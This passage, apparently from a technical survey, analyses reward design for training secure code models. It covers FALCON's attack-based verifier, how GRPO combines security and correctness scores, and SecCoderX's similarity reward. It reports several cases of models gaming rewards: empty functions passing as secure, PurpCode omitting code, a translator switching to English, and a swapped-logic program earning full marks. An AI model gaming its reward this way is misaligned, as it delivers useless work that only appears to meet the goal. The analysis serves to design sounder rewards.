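The checks in the third step are necessary because an attacker can produce a violation that the target didn't cause. A probe might define its own vulnerable `find_user` and attack that, or open a secret file itself and then report a leak. The first set of rules rejects both. The second discards a probe if the trace doesn't show that the probe called the target, or if the suspicious event can't be attributed to the target. Of 24,515 probes written for a benchmark of Python repositories, the rules rejected 2.05% before running them and 9.35% afterwards.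 For languages other than Python, the first set only matches patterns in the text, so it may miss an unusual way of replacing the target.

The crash check looks for memory errors and for aborts by a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory. The 21 detectors cover 33 CWE identifiers and require direct evidence. One detector checks whether the program has made files accessible to other users, and another checks whether it has returned a protected record to someone without permission. Le and colleagues wrote the rules from the CWE descriptions and did not tune them on benchmark results.

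### Which doubtful programs earn the reward

When FALCON helps a finished model repair its code, a language model judges the traces that the crash check and detectors leave unresolved. During reinforcement learning, only the crash check and detectors determine a program's security score. The score is 0 if they find a violation in at least one accepted trace and 1 otherwise, even if the result is uncertain or every probe was discarded.

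Le and colleagues chose this rule to keep false alarms from making the policy over-defensive. The cost is that several kinds of bad program get full marks:

- A program is vulnerable, but none of the probes triggers the flaw.
- A probe triggers the flaw, but no detector covers that type of weakness.
- The program uses the wrong function name, so the probes cannot reach it and produce no evidence.
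- The function does nothing, like the empty `find_user`, and survives every attack.

The functional tests have to catch the last two. They are no help with the first two, where the program may work perfectly well.

FALCON's training runs also reused the same probes throughout, to save computation. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, wrote the probes before training began, after reading solutions the policy had produced. Because the probes stay the same, the policy can learn to resist those particular inputs. For example, a version of `find_user` that rejects any name containing `OR` would block the probe above but remain open to other injections. Le and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose writing new probes periodically.

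The attacker's strength also matters. The researchers attacked GPT-5.4's solutions to CWEval's 119 tasks and counted the tasks on which at least one probe exposed a violation.

| Attacker | One probe requested | 5–10 probes | 10–20 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14.29% | 16.81% | 16.81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.97% | 33.61% | 38.66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.17% | 36.13% | 40.34% |

These figures show that a weak attacker misses many vulnerabilities that a stronger one finds, and that asking the weak one for more probes barely helps. They don't measure what share of the vulnerabilities the attackers found, because some of the attacked programs were secure. Qwen3-8B was not part of this comparison.

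Telling GPT-5.4 the correct CWE type did not help either. With two to five probes, it succeeded on 26.05% of the tasks with the hint and 26.89% without it. A wrong hint lowered the success rate to 16.81%, so FALCON lets the attacker choose what to look for.

### How accurate the verdicts are

Le and colleagues tested the verifier separately from the attacker. They ran CWEval's own security tests, for which the correct verdict is known, on programs written by three GPT models. The table gives the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate, and the gap between them.

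| Method | True positives | False positives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash check | 68.34% | 2.16% | 66 points |
| Crash check and detectors | 97.38% | 2.33% | 95 points |
| The same, with GPT-5-mini for unresolved traces | 99.83% | 2.73% | 97 points |
| GPT-5.2 reading every trace | 99.82% | 23.92% | 76 points |
| GPT-5.2 reading the source code | 71.95% | 50.43% | 22 points |
| CodeQL reading the source code | 33.58% | 17.95% | 16 points |

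GPT-5.2 did far better with traces than with source code. A trace shows a single execution, but to judge source code the model has to consider every possible one. Reading the source also cost almost twice as much as reading every trace, because the model wrote much longer answers.

Leaving the language model out during training makes little difference to detection on this benchmark. Adding GPT-5-mini raised the true-positive rate by about 2.5 points and the false-positive rate by 0.4. The language model may matter more for types of weakness that the 21 detectors don't cover.

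In this test, CWEval supplied the attacks and the verifier only had to recognise whether they succeeded, while CodeQL and the models reading source code had to find the flaws without that help. The comparison therefore does not show that FALCON finds 97% of vulnerabilities. If an attacker found a working attack for only half the vulnerable programs, the whole system's true-positive rate would be about 49%.

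The false-positive rate could also be higher in use, because FALCON rejects a program if any probe shows a violation. If each of ten probes had an independent 2.33% chance of a false alarm, FALCON would reject about 21% of secure programs. Errors on the same program probably occur together, which would make the true figure lower.

The crash check alone caught 68% of the successful attacks, which is surprisingly high because memory errors occur mainly in C and C++, and those languages account for only 52 of the 119 tasks. CWEval's tests may make programs stop abnormally more often than FALCON's own probes do. If so, the check would be less accurate on FALCON's probes.

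### Choosing a security reward

The best choice depends mainly on whether the generated code can run. Executed attacks give the strongest evidence, but they need a working environment for every task. An analyser suits tasks whose likely weaknesses have clear rules, and a learned detector can assess fragments in languages where neither an analyser nor executed attacks are available. The methods can also be combined. For instance, an analyser can cover paths that the attacks never reach.

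| | Static analyser | Learned detector | Executed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Choosing or writing rules | Collecting labelled code and training a model | Writing detectors and generating probes |
| Cost per program | Low for simple rules, high for tools such as CodeQL | Running a large model, 8 billion parameters in SecCoderX | Running several probes in a sandbox |
| Coverage | Weaknesses with a rule, including on paths that never run | Many CWE types, with uneven accuracy | Weaknesses that a probe triggers and the verifier recognises |
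| Typical miss | A flaw outside the rules, or one hidden by a rewrite | Vulnerable code that resembles secure code | A flaw that needs an input nobody tried |
| Typical false alarm | Safe code whose safeguard the rules do not recognise | Secure code that resembles vulnerable code | Harmless behaviour that matches a detector |
| Languages | Those the tool supports, only Python for Bandit | Those in the training data, nine in SecCoderX's first round | Those with a sandbox and probe checks, six in FALCON |
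| Code required | Must parse, and for some tools compile | Any text, including fragments | Must run |

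## Combining security and correctness in one reward

Tests and security checks produce separate scores, but GRPO needs a single number for each program. The formula that combines the scores matters most for programs that are correct or secure but not both, and these are common. Before training, REAL's 7-billion-parameter model wrote code that was both correct and secure on 11% of the SecCodePLT+ tasks, and code that was only one of the two on 47%.

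### Four formulas

Let $c$ be 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and let $s$ be 1 if the security check finds nothing and 0 otherwise. The main ways to combine them are:

- a weighted sum, $R = wc + (1-w)s$, where $w$ is the weight on correctness
- a product, $R = cs$, which pays only for programs that work and are secure
- a gate, $R = c + cs$, which pays for security only if the tests pass
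- a penalty, $R = c - \lambda(1-s)$, where the software adjusts $\lambda$ during training to keep the share of insecure programs below a limit

SecureCodeRL's reward is a weighted sum of correctness (0.6) and security (0.4), weights that Sijwali and Saha chose to favour correctness slightly. REAL uses equal weights. PurpCode's reward works like a product, and ReCode uses a gate for its reasoning scores. SecCoderX's tasks have no tests, so its security reward depends on a substitute for them. The same formulas can also combine two security scores, such as one from an analyser and one from an executed attack.

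For example, a model might make four attempts at `find_user`. One works but is insecure because it builds its query from strings. Two are empty functions, which are secure but broken. The last builds its query from strings and misspells the database table's name, so it is neither correct nor secure. The table shows the advantages GRPO gives these attempts if a program must pass every test.

| Reward | Works, insecure | Each empty function | Neither |
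|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Sum, 0.6 and 0.4 | +1.15 | +0.23 | −1.61 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.2$ | +1.69 | −0.39 | −0.91 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 2$ | −0.30 | +0.90 | −1.51 |

With equal weights, training reinforces the empty functions as strongly as the working program. With weights of 0.6 for correctness and 0.4 for security, the working program scores highest, but the empty functions still score 0.4, above the group's mean of 0.35, so they also become more likely. In this group, the empty functions' advantage turns negative only when correctness has more than two-thirds of the weight.

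If nothing in the group works, no weight is enough, because GRPO turns even a tiny difference in security scores into full-sized advantages.

The product gives all four samples a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The gate pushes the model towards working code first and secure code later. GRPO ignores any amount added to every reward in the group, so the penalty $c - \lambda(1-s)$ gives the same advantages as the sum $c + \lambda s$, with a weight $\lambda$ that changes. In this example, any $\lambda$ above 0.5 reinforces the empty functions.

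Now add a fifth program, which sends the name separately and meets both aims.

| Reward | Works, insecure | Each empty function | Neither | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 0 | 0 | −1.58 | +1.58 |
| Sum, 0.6 and 0.4 | +0.37 | −0.25 | −1.48 | +1.60 |
| Product | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | +2.00 |
| Gate | +0.50 | −0.75 | −0.75 | +1.75 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.2$ | +0.99 | −0.66 | −1.08 | +1.41 |
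| Penalty, $\lambda = 2$ | −0.59 | +0.39 | −1.57 | +1.37 |

Once the model sometimes writes a program that is both secure and correct, the choice of formula matters less, because every formula rewards that program most. The gate still reinforces working but insecure code, while the product penalises it as much as empty code. When every program in a group works, the gate's reward becomes $1 + s$, so the programs' rewards differ only by security.

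Partial credit for tests can change the ranking. The empty `find_user` passes one of its two tests, so $c$ is 0.5. REAL's average gives it 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the working version with the injection flaw. The product also ranks the empty function higher, and $c + cs$ gives both a reward of 1. A strict gate, which adds the security score only if every test passes, gives the working version 1 and the empty function 0.5.

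SecureCodeRL's scale has the same problem. A program that runs but prints nothing has a functional score of 0.4, so with a full security score its total is $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64$. This is higher than the 0.60 for a program that passes every test but gets 0 for security.

REAL nevertheless produced models whose code was usually both correct and clean, probably because they found such programs often enough during training. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with the smallest model's attempts at a database task. At first, its query was open to injection and used AND where the task required OR. Later, the model sent the values separately from the query but still used AND. It corrected the logic only near the end of training. The security score levelled off before the test score, so the model learned security, the easier skill, first.

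### PurpCode's all-or-nothing reward

PurpCode checks each response according to the type of prompt. It uses tests for ordinary programming problems, the analyser CodeGuru for code written for requests likely to lead to vulnerabilities, and a language model to judge answers to other security questions. The response must also give a safety analysis before the answer and must not repeat itself at length. A response earns a reward of 1 if it passes every check that applies to it and 0 otherwise.

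The model learned to omit code, because a response without code always passes the analyser. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the rule for security tasks so that a response earns a reward of 1 only if it contains code and the code is secure. A refusal without code earns 0.8, because the model should refuse malicious requests and a refusal is better than vulnerable code.

This rule does not require the code to work, so an empty `find_user` could still get the full reward. The model has to learn to write working programs from the ordinary programming problems in the same training mix.

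GRPO also changes the effect of the 0.8 reward for refusing. If two responses refuse and two contain vulnerable code, the refusals get an advantage of +1, the same as if their reward were 1. If three responses contain secure code and one refuses, the refusal gets an advantage of −1.73, although its reward is only 0.2 lower. In both groups, any refusal reward between 0 and 1 would give the same advantages.

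### Which score the model follows

A score that barely varies within a group has little influence, even with a large weight. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how closely GRPO's advantage $A$ follows each score in a very large group:

$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i}\operatorname{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

Here $R_i$ is one score after weighting, $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total. If the scores are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$.

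Suppose the model passes the tests on 2% of its attempts at a task and writes secure code on 50%. A pass-or-fail score with success rate $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.14 for correctness and 0.50 for security. Weighting correctness by 0.6 and security by 0.4 reduces these to 0.084 and 0.20. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.39 with correctness and 0.92 with security, despite security's smaller weight. If the model passed the tests half the time, the correlations would be 0.83 and 0.55. The relative influence of correctness and security therefore varies between tasks under the same weights, and it changes as the model improves.

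Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect when they trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and it sometimes answered in English. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred its translations to the starting model's only 35.6% of the time.

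Code models can similarly improve more on easy scores than on hard ones. Ouyang and colleagues added rewards that need no tests, such as Pylint's score, to the reward from tests. The total reward rose with each addition, but the test score stayed low and noisy, a problem they call reward dominance. DiffuCoder solved 14.9% of LiveCodeBench when trained on the test reward alone, and between 8.4% and 10.8% when trained on each of five reward mixtures.

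However, the extra rewards helped Dream-Coder. It scored 3.6% with tests alone, and four of the five mixtures raised this to between 8.7% and 11.1%. Rewards that are easy to earn may therefore help when the tests give almost no signal, but do harm when the tests give some.

An easy score can raise the total reward without affecting what the model learns. Once every program in a group contains extractable code, they all get the same score for it, so that score no longer affects the advantages. The damage from easy scores probably happens before then, or comes from graded scores such as Pylint's, which keep varying.

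### Normalising each score separately

One remedy is to compute an advantage for each score and then add the advantages:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is program $i$'s score on aim $k$, and $w_k$ is that aim's weight. MO-GRPO uses this formula with equal weights, so each score has about the same influence however much it varies. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a second step that rescales the results over the whole batch, so that updates don't grow with the number of scores.

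GDPO's main argument is that summing rewards discards information. In a group of two programs, plain GRPO gives totals of 0 and 1 the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. Normalising each score separately makes the gap in advantages twice as large when the better program wins on both scores as when it wins on one and ties on the other.

In the translation experiments, the Llama model trained with GRPO to write Chinese gave 68.7% of its answers in another language, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. Simpler fixes also worked. Penalising answers in the wrong language cut the rate to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. In the Japanese task, scaling the scores using averages and standard deviations from older data prevented the problem. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that giving the scores a reasonable scale matters more than normalising them within each group.

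Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on code by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 problems. The rewards were the share of tests passed and a bonus for short answers that passed every test. On four collections of problems, GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more of the tests than GRPO. On one of them, CodeContests, GDPO passed 65.8% and GRPO 63.2%.

They then added a reward for programs that run without errors. With GDPO, the share of CodeContests programs that crashed or failed to compile fell from 13.2% to 2.5%. But the share of tests passed fell on all four collections, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. The smaller drops may be noise, but the new reward did not depend on the tests, so a program could earn it by doing very little.

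Separate normalisation has the same weakness in the four-program group. With equal weights, the working program gets +0.73, each empty function +0.42 and the last program −1.58. GDPO's rescaling over the batch would change the sizes of these values but not their signs, so training would still make the empty functions more likely.

Equal weights can also remove the signal. If every program in a group is either working and insecure or broken and secure, the correctness and security advantages are exact opposites and sum to zero. *GDPO* presents a group of three with this pattern as a case where its method preserves the difference, but its formula gives zero unless the weights differ.

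Normalising also amplifies errors. If the security check wrongly flags one of ten secure programs, that program's normalised security reward is −3, however unreliable the check is. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are unsuitable when one reward model is less reliable or one aim matters more, and propose adding weights.

However, changing a weight may have little effect if one aim is much easier to achieve than the other. In a mathematics experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers and for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit, and only lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

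A gate that gave the length reward only for correct answers had a larger effect. It raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, from 53.1% to 57.7%. The starting model had scored 55.4%, so training without the gate had lowered accuracy. However, the gate also increased the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO with the same gate reached only 53.3%, which suggests that the gate and separate normalisation work best together.

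### Letting the penalty adjust itself

Instead of choosing a weight, researchers can choose a result, such as at most 5% insecure programs, and let the software find the penalty. Formally, training maximises the average of $c$ while keeping the average of $1-s$ at or below a limit $\delta$. After each batch, the software measures the insecure share $\bar v$ and updates the penalty:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar v - \delta)\bigr)$$

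The constant $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty weight $\lambda$ changes. With a limit of 5%, an insecure share of 45% and $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ rises by 0.04 per step. If the share stays that high, $\lambda$ passes 0.5 after 13 steps, and training on the four-program group begins to reinforce empty functions, which satisfy the limit. Maximising security while requiring a minimum pass rate on the tests is safer, because the weight on correctness then rises whenever the pass rate falls below the minimum.

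In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues applied constraints to training with several rewards, aiming to raise each reward only to the point where further increases stop improving the text. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single reward model. It located that point in several trial runs by comparing the reward model's scores with those of a more trusted model, and kept the most cautious estimate. Safe RLHF, another early method, trains a chatbot to be helpful while keeping a second model's estimate of harm below a limit. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) criticises Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than ordinary training, because the policy and the penalty change at the same time.

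In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the penalty worked as intended, rising while the estimated harm was above the limit and falling once it was below. A looser limit made the answers more helpful but also more harmful. None of these methods was developed for secure code.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) points out that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it changes the update that the penalty is supposed to produce. If four programs all work but two are insecure, the secure ones get an advantage of +1 and the insecure ones get −1 for any $\lambda$ above zero, so lowering the penalty from 10 to 0.01 doesn't change the advantages. *Faithful GRPO* (2026), which trains models to answer spatial questions about images, avoids this by normalising each score first and then multiplying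 the constraint's advantage by $\lambda$.

According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the theoretical guarantees also hold only on average, and averaging the weights of a large model over training is not practical, so the model at the end of training may still break the limit. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the limit. This removes the moving penalty but brings back the problem of choosing the penalty's size.

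### Setting the weights and watching the curves

These results suggest a procedure for tasks that have tests:

1. Calculate the reward by hand for a program that meets both aims, a working but insecure one, an empty function, a refusal and a program that doesn't run. If the empty function beats the working program, change the formula before trying new weights.
2. Sample about ten programs per task from the starting model on a few hundred tasks. For each score, record the success rate, the standard deviation within groups, and the share of groups in which it varies.
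3. Pay for security only if every test passes. If almost no programs pass, choose easier tasks. A long first stage on tests alone is risky, because in REAL it nearly eliminated secure database code.
4. Normalise each score separately and start with equal weights. Lower the weight of a security check that raises many false alarms.
5. Compare short runs with clearly different security weights, such as 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Choose the one with the highest share of held-out tasks on which the program both works and is secure.

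During training, the total reward is the least informative curve. The following ones show what is changing:

| Curve | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Average of each score before weighting | The total rises while the test score stays flat |
| Share of groups in which each score varies | A share near zero, which means the score has almost no influence |
| Correlation of each score with the advantage | Security far above correctness |
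| Program length and share of refusals | Programs get shorter or refusals more frequent |
| Penalty $\lambda$, if there is one | It keeps rising without bringing the score within its limit |

The software should also count how many programs are both correct and secure, only correct, only secure, or neither, because separate averages don't show how many programs meet both aims. If 60% of programs work and 60% are secure, anywhere from 20% to 60% could be both. A rising security score is good if programs are moving from "only correct" to "both", but if the "only secure" group is growing, the model may be learning to write empty functions.

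## Keeping code functional when there are no tests

Rewarding security only when the tests pass requires tests, and SecCoderX's 24,000 tasks have none. Wu and colleagues considered it too expensive to write good tests for so many different tasks. They also decided against using a language model to judge functionality during training, because commercial models cost too much and open ones are unreliable. Instead, they compare each rollout with a reference program that the model wrote for the same task before training. A rollout earns a high reward if the detector classifies it as secure and it stays close to the reference in length and structure.

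This assumes that the old program mostly works and that a security fix changes only a small part of it. Both are true of the first version of `find_user`, where the fix changes only the query and the call that sends it.

### The terms of the reward

The reward combines four scores:

- **Format** is 1 if the answer puts its code between triple backticks, and 0 otherwise.
- **Security** is 2 if the detector's verdict is "Not Vulnerable", and 0 otherwise.
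- **Length** depends on how the program's line count compares with the reference program's.
- **Tree similarity** is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the reference program's structure the new program keeps.

| Lines compared with the reference | Length score | For a ten-line reference |
|---|---|---|
| From 30% fewer to 50% more | 1 | 7 to 15 lines |
| Between 30% and 50% fewer | −0.5 | 6 lines |
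| At least 50% fewer, or over 50% more | −2 | 5 lines or fewer, 16 or more |

The limits allow more growth than shrinkage because most security fixes add code, such as a check on the input.

Tree similarity compares programs using their syntax trees, which represent code as nested parts, such as a function containing an `if` statement that contains a condition and a `return`. The software parses the reference program and the new program, removes the leaves of each tree, which hold the names of variables and functions, and lists every subtree, meaning a part together with everything inside it. The similarity is the share of the reference program's subtrees that also occur in the new program. Deleting code lowers the score, but adding code next to the old parts lowers it only slightly.

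The total reward is

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{security}} + r_{\text{length}} + r_{\text{security}} \cdot r_{\text{length}} \cdot (1 + r_{\text{tree}})$$

The last term, which combines security and tree similarity, is zero for an insecure program, so only format and length affect that program's score. A correctly formatted, secure program of acceptable length scores $6 + 2r_{\text{tree}}$, which is between 6 and 8.

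### Five programs and their scores

Wu and colleagues give no worked examples, so the totals below come from putting numbers into their formula, with a format score of 1 for every program.

| Program | Security | Length | Tree similarity | Last term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure patch of similar length | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Unchanged insecure program | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Empty program | 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 | −3 |
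| Secure program that keeps the original and adds 60% more lines | 2 | −2 | 0.9 | −7.6 | −6.6 |
| Program judged secure, with variables wrongly swapped | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The first three totals are in a sensible order. The patch scores far above the insecure original, and the empty program scores below both, so a model can no longer earn a high reward by deleting its code.

The fourth case shows a flaw in the formula, which scores a long but sound fix below empty code. When the length score is negative, the last term penalizes both security and similarity. An insecure program with 60% more lines scores −1, and making it secure lowers its reward by 5.6, to −6.6. Keeping more of the original code also lowers the reward, since the same fix would score −3.8 if its similarity were only 0.2. For a five-line reference, three extra lines are enough to cause this.

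The fifth case shows that nothing in the reward checks whether the program runs or does its job. Suppose this is the reference program, and the detector considers it secure:

```python
def transfer(accounts, source, target, amount):
    if accounts[source] < amount:
        raise ValueError("not enough money")
    accounts[source] -= amount
    accounts[target] += amount
```

If a rollout swaps `source` and `target` in the last two lines, the program takes the money from the recipient and gives it to the payer. The length is unchanged, and the syntax tree still matches because the comparison ignores names. The program therefore scores 8, the maximum, as a correct copy would.

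If these five programs formed one GRPO group, the swapped program would get the highest advantage (+1.11), the patch would get +1.04, and the long fix would get the lowest (−1.43).

A program that shares no structure with the reference still scores 6 if it has the right length and the detector classifies it as secure, while the working but insecure original scores 2. Structural closeness adds at most 2 points, so most of the protection against useless code comes from counting lines.

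The detector's mistakes can also lead to high rewards for insecure code. A copy of an insecure reference scores 2 if the detector finds the flaw. If the detector misses it, the copy scores 8, which is more than a real patch scores. The detector missed about one vulnerable program in five on its benchmarks.

Once all rollouts for a task have the right length and format and pass the detector, their scores differ only in tree similarity. GRPO turns even small score differences into full-sized advantages, so further training on that task teaches the model to copy the structure of the task's old program as closely as it can while still passing the detector.

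### Results against SafeCoder and ProSec

Wu and colleagues trained three models with SecCoderX and compared the results with those of two earlier methods from 2024, SafeCoder and ProSec. SafeCoder fine-tunes a model on selected examples of secure code, while ProSec uses preference training on synthetic examples. Unlike SecCoderX, both add general programming data to limit the loss of functionality.

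The comparison uses two benchmarks, CWEval and CyberSecEval. The safety rate is the share of programs that the benchmark's checker classifies as secure. Each program also gets a functionality score from 0 to 1, which on CWEval is the share of unit tests it passes. CyberSecEval has no unit tests, so Gemini-2.5-Flash grades each program from 0 to 5, and Wu and colleagues divide the grade by 5. The Effective Safety Rate (ESR) is the average functionality score over all tasks, with an insecure program counted as 0 however well it works.

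The table gives the average over the two benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model and training | Safety | Functionality | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, untrained | 43.99 | 39.39 | 19.96 |
| with ProSec | 46.48 | 20.65 | 11.60 |
| with SafeCoder | 50.04 | 30.88 | 17.15 |
| with SecCoderX | 48.97 | 41.76 | 21.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, untrained | 47.58 | 52.36 | 28.44 |
| with ProSec | 43.11 | 23.54 | 13.08 |
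| with SafeCoder | 44.44 | 37.66 | 19.49 |
| with SecCoderX | 55.36 | 50.99 | 31.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | 47.57 | 57.25 | 32.45 |
| with ProSec | 48.30 | 37.15 | 20.53 |
| with SafeCoder | 43.71 | 40.35 | 20.15 |
| with SecCoderX | 54.03 | 56.31 | 35.82 |

SecCoderX has the highest ESR on all three models. It raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's ESR from 32.45 to 35.82, while functionality fell from 57.25 to 56.31. ProSec and SafeCoder reduced the same model's ESR to 20.53 and 20.15, mainly because the code worked less often.

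Wu and colleagues describe the improvement as approximately 10%. This is a relative gain (35.82 is 10.4% more than 32.45), and the absolute gains are 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points. Their other headline figures, an 11% to 16% higher safety rate for SecCoderX and a 14% to 54% loss of ESR for the earlier methods, are also relative.

The comparison with ProSec on the largest Qwen model is not entirely fair. ProSec's developers had not released a version of that model, so Wu and colleagues trained one on ProSec data prepared for CodeLlama. Qwen may learn less from examples based on another model's typical outputs. But even with CodeLlama, ProSec cut ESR from 19.96 to 11.60, so the mismatch probably explains only part of the poor result.

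After training with SecCoderX, all three models also solved more ordinary programming problems at the first attempt on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with more tests. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on HumanEval+ rose from 79.88% to 82.74%. The share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts rose in three of the six comparisons and fell in the other three. Training on the reference programs' length and structure may have made the models more consistent without increasing the number of problems they could solve.

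Using a larger model is another way to get more code that is both secure and working. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, with no security training, had an ESR of 41.83, compared with 35.82 for the trained 7-billion-parameter model. Its safety rate was slightly lower, at 53.14%, but its code worked more often. PurpCode's 14-billion-parameter model had a higher safety rate than either, but its ESR was only 31.98. Its functionality score was 50.46, which is consistent with a security reward that does not require working code.

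Wu and colleagues did not compare SecCoderX with sampling several programs from the untrained model and using the detector to choose one. This comparison is important because sampling needs no policy training, although it takes more compute each time someone uses the model. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested 66 techniques for improving code against choosing among several samples. Only one technique did better on its main goal by more than the statistical uncertainty, about as many as chance alone would produce.

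### The two benchmarks disagree

Dividing ESR by the safety rate gives the average functionality of the secure programs alone. These figures are calculated from the published results.

| Model | CWEval, before | CWEval, after SecCoderX | CyberSecEval, before | CyberSecEval, after SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 81% | 74% | 33% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 93% | 82% | 42% | 43% |
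| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98% | 89% | 52% | 54% |

On CWEval, which uses tests to measure functionality, all three models' secure programs worked less well after training. On CyberSecEval, where a language model grades the programs, they scored slightly higher.

For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the number of secure programs on CWEval rose from 40 to 46 out of 119. But ESR rose only from 32.91 to 34.31, which is equivalent to fewer than two more fully working programs and could be sampling error. CodeLlama's ESR on CWEval fell from 18.96 to 18.07. Most of the average gain for these two models therefore comes from CyberSecEval.

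The fall on CWEval does not prove that training broke programs that used to work, because some newly secure programs may belong to harder tasks, which would lower the average. However, average functionality over all CWEval tasks also fell for both Qwen models, by 4.1 points for the larger one. Wu and colleagues checked the language model's grades for 50 programs by hand and found the "vast majority" correct, but they do not give the number.

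### Which terms helped

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with one score removed at a time. The table gives the change from the full reward in percentage points, averaged over both benchmarks.

| Score removed | Safety | Functionality | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | −5.95 | +3.38 | −2.61 |
| Length | −5.73 | +0.82 | −2.30 |
| Tree similarity | +1.97 | −5.55 | +0.54 |
| Format | +1.39 | −1.67 | +0.61 |

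Removing the security score also sets the last term to zero, which leaves only format and length in the reward. This run still had an ESR of 33.21, 0.76 points above the untrained model, and its functionality score was 2.4 points higher. Up to a quarter of SecCoderX's gain in ESR may therefore come from something other than the detector.

Removing the length score raised functionality slightly and reduced safety. This result is harder to explain, because functionality should have fallen if the score prevents the model from writing empty programs. Wu and colleagues suggest that the length limit keeps the search close to the original program, where the model can find small patches. They do not specify how they removed the score. Setting it to zero in the formula would also have removed the last term, including tree similarity, while replacing it with 1 in that term would have let similarity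 keep the programs close to the reference. The experiment therefore does not show how much protection the length score gives by itself.

The most surprising result came from removing tree similarity, which Wu and colleagues call a critical anchor for functionality. Functionality fell by 5.55 points, but ESR, the measure they chose for secure code that works, rose slightly, by 0.54.

On CWEval, removing tree similarity lowered functionality from 56.09 to 47.04 but raised ESR from 34.31 to 37.03. Both changes are possible because ESR ignores insecure programs. Those programs account for the difference between functionality and ESR, which fell from 21.8 to 10.0 points, so tree similarity mainly kept insecure programs working on this benchmark. On CyberSecEval, removing it reduced ESR from 37.32 to 35.68, so there it helped secure programs.

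Whether to keep the term depends on how people will use the model. If they reject all insecure code, the lost functionality on CWEval hardly matters. If many requests carry little security risk, or nobody checks the code, a general loss of 5.55 points is serious. Removing tree similarity or format changes ESR too little to settle the question, given only one reported result for each version.

### When the old program is a good guide

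Systems before SecCoderX also compared programs with a reference, usually a trusted solution. PPOCoder, an early example, added tree similarity to a reward based on compiling and testing the program. According to the formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (2023), PPOCoder measured the share of the new program's subtrees that occurred in expert solutions, so extra code lowered the score. SecCoderX instead divides by the number of subtrees in the reference program, which suits security patches that add checks.

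*Large Language Model for Verilog Generation with Code-Structure-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained a model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, with a reward based on tree similarity rather than tests. Programs that did not parse got a negative reward.

In *DHRCL*, Wang, Li and Cheng (2026) combined tests with similarity to a verified solution. Adding the similarity score raised the average share of problems solved at the first attempt from 49.7% to 50.3%, and average tree similarity from 0.62 to 0.68. They warn that programs with similar structure may do different things. The small gain in correctness supports using similarity alongside tests, but gives little reason to expect it to replace them.

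The best reward also depends on the difficulty of the training tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that similarity to a correct solution was the best single reward for HumanEval when they trained on easy tasks, while the style checker Pylint did better when they trained on hard ones. One possible reason is that easy tasks have fewer sensible solutions, so a correct program is more likely to resemble the reference solution.

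SecCoderX's reference is the untrained model's own answer, which nobody has checked. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs passed an average of 60% of CWEval's unit tests. If the model does about as well on the training tasks, many references contain errors, and programs that keep those errors earn a higher reward.

Wu and colleagues' own example of a successful fix may contain such an error. The task is to add a slash to a string unless the string exceeds a size limit, but both the old and new C functions also reject a string whose length equals the limit. The new function copies the text more safely but keeps what looks like the original mistake. It also has a different name, which would break any code that called the old one, and tree similarity would not detect this.

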